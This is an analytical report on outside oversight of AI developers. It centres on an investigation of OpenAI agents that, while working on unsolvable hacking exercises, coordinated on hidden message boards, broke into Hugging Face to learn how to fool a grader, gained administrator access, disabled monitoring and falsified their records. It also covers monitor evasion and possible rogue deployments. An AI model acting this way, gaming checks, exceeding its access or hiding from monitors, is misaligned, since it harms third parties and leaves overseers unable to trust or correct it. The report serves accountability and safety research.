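METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed on the published evidence alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, as did months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Some of Anthropic's unpublished information, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped.

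The timing of a review matters as much as its verdict for approval decisions. METR began its formal review on 6 March, after the release, and some of the evidence that settled the question did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. Anthropic probably reached the right answer, but its method could not have established it. Such a method may work while the true risk is far below the threshold and fail once the risk is close to it. Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same complaint in February in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down", and he doubted that it would reliably get the right answer on Opus 5. Anthropic itself expected such assessments to become substantially more ambiguous.

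Anthropic's later survey on Mythos had a much bigger sample, which makes the average answer more precise but does not remove an error that most of the staff share.

For other models in 2026, the company relied on comparisons with its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one, based on tests that included automated AI research. The July system card for Claude Opus 5 judges it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

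Judging a new model by comparison with an earlier one saves effort and is sensible when the earlier assessment was sound, but any error in that assessment carries over to every model compared with the earlier one. Comparing overall ability can also hide a particular strength. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in several aspects of programming and in long stretches of computer-based work, and both matter more for automating AI research than a model's average ability does. Comparison also appeals to the staff making the decision because, when a new model ranks below an existing one, they never have to ask whether the existing one was safe.

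### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company in San Francisco. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

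According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It cites the company's October report that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

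OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta's office says the extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

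Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about the cause of the incident. Bonta's theory is that the insiders knew their models were dangerous and the testing environment was flawed, and went ahead anyway. If he is right, more expertise inside the company would not have helped. OpenAI presents the incident as part of a problem that the whole industry is still learning to solve, which makes the cause seem more like a lack of knowledge. But a problem shared by every laboratory could equally result from commercial pressure they all face.

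Florida seeks injunctions, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once per named defendant, the penalties for the two would total only $400,000. Unless it counts violations much more broadly, an order to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models would matter far more to the company. The state has already asked a court for such an order. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes Florida's attorney general inviting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down.

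### The approvals nobody hears about

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from announcements, leaks, lawsuits or incidents that damaged somebody else's systems, and a routine approval produces none of these. The research runs that OpenAI began in May and June became public only because one of the resulting models attacked another company.

Suppose that a developer's staff raise serious concerns about ten training runs in a year. Management stops two of the runs and announces both decisions. The other eight go ahead and cause no harm. The public hears of only two concerns, so the developer appears to stop a run whenever its staff raise a serious concern. Someone with the internal files would see that it did so one time in five.

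Selective disclosure can also make a developer look worse than it is. A company that quietly cancels a risky run gets no credit for it, and one that searches its logs and reports what it finds will appear more dangerous than a rival that never looked. OpenAI's 80 incidents are hard to interpret because nobody outside the company knows how many tests it ran, or how many similar incidents its competitors would find if they searched as thoroughly.

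Milgrom's reasoning about silence is little help here, because outsiders usually don't know that a training run has taken place, let alone that somebody objected to it. A reviewer would need a complete list of the runs a developer considered, with the names of those who decided, the risk they estimated beforehand, any objections, and what happened afterwards. Even if the list were confidential, the reviewer could use it to work out how often staff objections changed a decision and how often staff underestimated the risk.

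## What outside investigators found inside AI companies

Since October 2025, a few outsiders have seen some of the AI companies' internal files. Nearly all of them came from METR, the research organisation that criticised Anthropic's staff survey. Most public information about their work comes from METR's own accounts, from which the companies could remove confidential material before publication. None of these inquiries set out to decide whether a particular training run should go ahead, so they are evidence of how much outsiders can learn, but not of how well they would use a veto.

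### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risk that AI agents used inside a developer might deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out step by step before it acts. They also told METR how their staff used agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the published version, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

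METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for its supporters, says that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

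METR drew its evidence about agents' motives from published reports, its own tests and incidents that the companies had reported to it privately. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or seem to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. Staff at one developer would not normally see a rival's unpublished incidents, so METR had a wider view of this question than any of the companies it was examining.

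METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and had weaknesses. One of its researchers spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to examine the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher concluded that a skilled person could evade it with modest effort. METR still thought evading it would be very hard for the models of the time, because the monitors could also read the models' planning.

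That reassurance depends on models doing their difficult thinking in readable text. METR had some evidence of its own for this, including tests of how well models performed without written reasoning. But it also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, which an outsider would need the training records to check.

METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind, though it makes that claim in a summary written for supporters. Events soon bore out METR's forecast. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and on 26 June they gained administrator access to an internal system. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. The finding that agents could not hide a large operation applied only if the company was actively looking, and OpenAI took a week to realise that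 its own models were responsible. Even METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had not expected anything like the attack, and she titled her personal account in Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### Six days at OpenAI

Cotra investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices with Hjalmar Wijk, also of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps they had reported, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

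METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigators' understanding changed from one visit to the next.

| Visit | Material | What the investigators could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 agent transcripts, later about 285, and the full store of messages late on the last day | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know how complete the data was |
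| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts and the message store | What kinds of message the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | The order of events, who wrote and read the messages, and how the large joint projects developed |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators tested how much this search had missed. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

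OpenAI's staff had apparently not measured how much their selection of transcripts left out until the investigators did, which is the clearest sign of outsiders finding something the staff had not. For the third visit, the company used a simpler rule and supplied transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The investigators repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of what the agents had done on the board.

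### Why the agents attacked

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, found one another, and pooled their work.

According to METR, the agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers themselves, so they had no need to steal them. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer improperly, and they wanted a way to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers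 they already had.

The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found three to six that had briefly considered it, but none that had done it. On the third visit, they found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every known case was an obvious, small-scale experiment, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification.

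The investigators' account points to unsolvable exercises and to agents that will cooperate to get around a rule. A reviewer who knew only that the agents had stolen data might have recommended better protection for the answer key. The account does not explain how the models came to behave this way. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but pursuing this was outside the inquiry's scope.

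### Asking AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), too much for the three investigators to read in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could.

The investigators reported that their analysis agents were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description.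 The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second one, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have spotted any. They thought a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also said a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

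Some of their findings are therefore firmer than others. The estimate that the data was more than 90% complete comes from a test with a stated method, and OpenAI had repeated an earlier version of it. The stories about individual agents are weaker, because an AI system chose many of them and the investigators could not always read enough of the transcript to confirm them. The finding about motive is somewhere in between, because it draws on a great many messages and on reasoning, some of which the investigators read themselves.

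More time would have helped the investigators as much as more data. They ran 12 searches across the whole collection and did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them. An insider's familiarity with the models would have helped little here, since OpenAI's staff faced the same volume of text.

### Two accounts of one attack

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. The two reports are not independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work and the investigators relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in. Where the reports agree about which systems the agents reached and when, the agreement therefore adds little evidence. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

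The outside investigators drew a weaker conclusion about prevention than OpenAI had from its retrospective tests. Their remit did not include assessing whether the company's commercial safeguards would have stopped the attack, and they said only that the filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The outside investigators also covered a shorter period. OpenAI limited them to 26 June through 13 July, and virtually everything they read dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The investigators also could not assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

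Anyone deciding whether training could safely resume would have needed answers on those points. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run two days after the report came out. METR had called for broader investigations that would trace misbehaviour to specific training runs and test whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* noted that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months.

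OpenAI could also redact non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could not run that model. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and told them its own researchers had no access either.

METR also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with the companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It admitted that these considerations had affected decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions. Tirole's inspector was in a similar position. METR's disclosure does not show how much these considerations affected the report.

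### Anthropic's missing test sessions

Anthropic also discovered that its first search of its own records had been incomplete. That search, which the company began after the Hugging Face attack, covered 141,006 test sessions and exposed Claude's three breaches. In August staff realised they had missed another set of sessions. These revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

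Anthropic then signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the incidents, with an initial term of eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. This scope is wider than OpenAI allowed in July, and it would let METR check whether the behaviour was part of a pattern. No results appear to be public yet.

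### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe. The earliest review concerned sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. Two of their colleagues wrote an internal review, which Anthropic published alongside METR's.

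For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts of the risk report with and without the redactions, so METR could judge what the public could not see. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and found the evidence reasonably complete and the redactions justified on balance.

METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic then sent a revised version on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revision, METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but it wanted more analysis in places. METR worked from an unredacted text, and the exchange took about a month, finishing after the model's release.

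METR was more critical of the argument about automated research that relied on the staff survey. Even after assessing the changes Anthropic planned to make, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

In all of these cases, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. This could mean that Anthropic's staff judged well or that METR was inclined to defer to them, though METR's criticism of the automated-research argument makes deference less likely. In November 2026, METR disagreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

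### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reached that judgment after seeing far more than drafts. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. This access may partly explain the stronger disagreement, but the models had also become more capable since the spring, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

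METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) aimed mainly to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

This estimate allows a rare comparison between insiders and outsiders on the same question. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's technical document on Claude Haiku 5.5 put the company-wide figure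 at 1.7 times. METR's equivalent figure was 1.9, and Infobae reports that it was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. METR, which had access to the data, came much closer to Anthropic's published estimate than to the staff's answers.

The outsiders' expectations were further off before METR had this access. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz complains that people inside the laboratories had publicly warned of the acceleration and that outsiders should have believed them. This is good evidence for the insiders' claim to know more, though the outsiders caught up within eleven weeks.

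The outside investigators did not learn everything that company researchers knew. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so some of METR's uncertainty was not due to its being an outsider.

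Readers of the published report have much less to go on than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say how far they depended on redacted material. The public must still trust METR where it previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR has less reason to be wrong.

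### How long an outsider needs

The three investigators took six days to answer a narrow question about what some agents had done and why. They were already specialists in AI risk, and METR had tested OpenAI's internal models earlier in the year, so people new to the subject would have needed longer. Examining one company's monitoring took a researcher three weeks. Assessing a company's whole research programme took eleven weeks and left important parts of it unsettled.

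Outside investigators also save time when they return to a company. METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research argument used confidential information from an earlier review, and each visit to OpenAI built on the last. Changing the evaluator for every inquiry would protect against capture, but each new evaluator would have to learn much of what the previous one already knew.

Explanations from staff mattered most where the data was hard to read without context. Until their third visit, the Hugging Face investigators thought a word that kept appearing in the messages meant a phase of a project, when it was part of an agent's name. OpenAI's staff explained how they had put the datasets together, gave the investigators 20 exact timestamps to check their reconstruction against, and helped them examine 18.8 million entries that were not in their dataset. The investigators also had to take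 some statements on trust, including OpenAI's assurances that the transcripts were unredacted and that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July.

The outsiders made their own judgments, though. The investigators designed the test that exposed the missing transcripts, and METR decided that the productivity polls were worth little. Both depended on company staff mainly for data and context, which a company can hand over in days if it wants to.

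The length of these inquiries matters for approval because companies keep training new models in the meantime. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer ones, according to The Indian Express. An outsider who starts from nothing after a model exists will usually report too late to influence its successor. This is one reason OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company for longer.

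None of these cases tested what happens when a company is reluctant, because all the companies had invited the outsiders in. On 3 August, the Hugging Face investigators told OpenAI it could either supply broader data or let them proceed with what they had and describe its limits. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling the rest would take substantial extra time. It collected the larger set only after the investigators showed how much was missing. If it had refused, their report would have been based on about 30% of the activity behind the attack.

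## Terms on which evaluators are embedded in AI companies

During the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators had to ask OpenAI for better data on successive visits. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, works under an agreement that sets in advance what they may see, whom they may question and what they may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such arrangements in September 2026 and have since announced several, on very different terms.

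### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman described this as "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". Both phrases are from a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

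A safety researcher on a developer's staff can search the code, ask a colleague in another team about an odd result and follow up on the answer, usually without saying in advance what they are looking for. An outside evaluator needs the same freedom, because they may think of the best question only after seeing the evidence. The Hugging Face investigators thought of testing OpenAI's transcripts for gaps only after they had started working with the transcripts.

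Evaluators had wanted closer access for years. In 2024, METR considered the companies' unwillingness to share access and information a bigger obstacle than its own limited capacity or expertise, especially for lighter arrangements, such as having a METR employee observe a company's processes instead of running a full evaluation. An Anthropic employee disagreed, saying they knew of no third party that could perform a strong audit. METR's dealings with the companies were informal at the time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that the companies had given METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but that METR wanted formal commitments. METR also worried that people wrongly believed it officially oversaw all the laboratories.

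In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo considers this insufficient for three reasons. A misaligned model could do serious harm during internal deployment, for instance by trying to poison its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and testing the model cannot show whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo adds that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

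The companies' first negotiating positions fell well short of the pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

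### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

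Accenture is already a customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a partner that helps other firms deploy Claude, according to the pseudonymous blog post *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator* (claudenews, 2026). The post reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and admits that the arrangement is flawed, but argues that nobody has yet built a better one and that experience of real deployments helps an evaluator. A pseudonymous blog is weak evidence for these details, but if they are right, findings that discouraged companies from using Claude would lose Accenture business.

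That is in tension with a test that Anthropic published in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they evaluate, and named financial and operational dependence as problems. Anthropic's fees may be a small part of Accenture's income, but someone other than Anthropic would need to judge whether the relationship passes the test.

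Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in the same announcement. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. It said the aim was to close the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about the developers' systems.

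Other evaluators will get less. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| Second | More information | Without approval, apart from redactions that evaluators may dispute in public | None named |
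| Third | Employee-like access | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic has said that it might expand SecureBio's access after the review. It is also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

Anthropic gave up the power to block METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. CNA reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while UA.News instead lists these as examples of material that Anthropic may remove from reports.

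The difference matters most for architecture. METR's reassurance about monitoring relied partly on models reasoning in readable text, and a change of architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read. METR might notice the effect in its tests, but it would know what to test for if it were told about the change.

Three weeks after this announcement, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had begun the work in August, so an earlier agreement may have applied. Its next report should better show how narrow the October categories are in practice.

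The team may also be too small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because reading its internal reviews, training documents and incident reports would take most of their time. Krell works for a security vendor and was commenting on a news story, but METR's experience supports him, since it spent eleven weeks on one question about research speed. Six people could still examine a few important decisions thoroughly if they were free to choose which ones.

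### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment teams. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says that all three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI's spokesperson said the misconduct went further and that nobody had lost their job for raising safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that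 OpenAI later referred to another breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned.

The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext. Balesni wrote that in his exit call the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing. All three had recently expressed alarm publicly about the dangers of AI or about OpenAI's conduct. Korbak had also written that he was very happy that he was allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what the company did.

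Public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a rule about confidential information while trying to help outside investigators, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against its critics. OpenAI may be unable to publish details of the alleged breach without revealing more confidential information.

The dismissals could affect embedded evaluation even if they were justified, because evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk. In an open letter, the three dismissed employees asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor models' behaviour and to support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. They warned that their dismissal was already having a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. It responded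 with a public statement and an internal memo, according to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI had already tried a form of embedding from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their company devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended.

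On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of their internal workings. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's post at length. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research describes its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A dash in the table marks a term that neither these accounts nor the press reports give.

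| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, including failures that its tests and monitors missed | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Analysis of models' internals to monitor and debug training runs |
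| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Staff | Six | — | A team that OpenAI must approve | — |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Model internals |
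| Whom they may talk to | Employees on an approved list | — | Researchers who can provide context | OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for the work |
| Payment | — | — | None, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace | — |
| Publication | Two reports | — | One report, without results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | Non-public information | — |

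The press reports describe Apollo's terms most fully. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays another TechCrunch report, says that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might make the company look bad.

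That last promise is hard to enforce, because only OpenAI knows what it has withheld and why. Apollo protects itself through what it calls meta-transparency, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A reader who knows that OpenAI withheld a dataset can suspect that it was unfavourable, much as Milgrom's buyer distrusts a seller who withholds information. The suspicion can only be mild, though, because OpenAI may have had an innocent reason.

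Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which an ordinary colleague would not have to do. OpenAI would probably learn who made contact, so an employee with a complaint about management has little reason to contact Apollo.

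Apollo also needs attestation, a formal confirmation from OpenAI, before it publishes anything based on a conversation with staff. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for several days during a training run, Apollo could publish this if OpenAI attested to it or if Apollo found the gap independently in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

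There is a reasonable case for the attestation rule, since staff misremember things and gossip is often wrong. The rule also lets OpenAI correct mistakes quickly before publication. But it lets the company decide which conversations Apollo can use as evidence, unless Apollo can find the same information in the records it is allowed to see.

None of the four teams can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. A safety case gives the training team's conclusions. Messages written while the team was preparing it might also show who had doubts and how colleagues answered them, which would help anyone judge whether an approval was sound.

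### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce says in its pilot announcement that its access will go beyond what outside evaluators have generally had, but will not be comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI will decide on any requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Von Arx told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because staff can point out an evaluator's blind spots. Mowshowitz says none of the pilots tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. METR had asked for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower.

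The dismissed researchers see the pilots as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that such terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalled watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access during the week he left. When he asked colleagues why the talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment, he said, "Nobody had a good answer". Balesni is in dispute with the company, but the pilots' published terms are consistent with his account.

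Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurance at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

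Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has not yet provided what Altman promised. The pilots are still better for the public than the summer exercise, because Apollo and Transluce can both say when OpenAI's restrictions affect their conclusions. Nathan Calvin, a policy campaigner, criticised the narrowness of METR's pilot but called the four collaborations a reasonable first step towards broader ones. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence decisions to release models.

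### The companies' reasons for limits

Developers worry most that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. The risk is real because a specialist evaluator, unlike an employee, often works for several rival developers. The companies and evaluators have discussed having staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

The drawbacks of the second measure depend on whether it applies to people or to organisations. METR's Frontier Risk Report was useful partly because METR had seen unpublished incidents at several companies, which would be impossible if organisations were barred from working with more than one. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so no general ban on organisations doing this can be in force. A ban that applied only to individuals would protect most of the secrets and still let METR compare conclusions across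 its teams.

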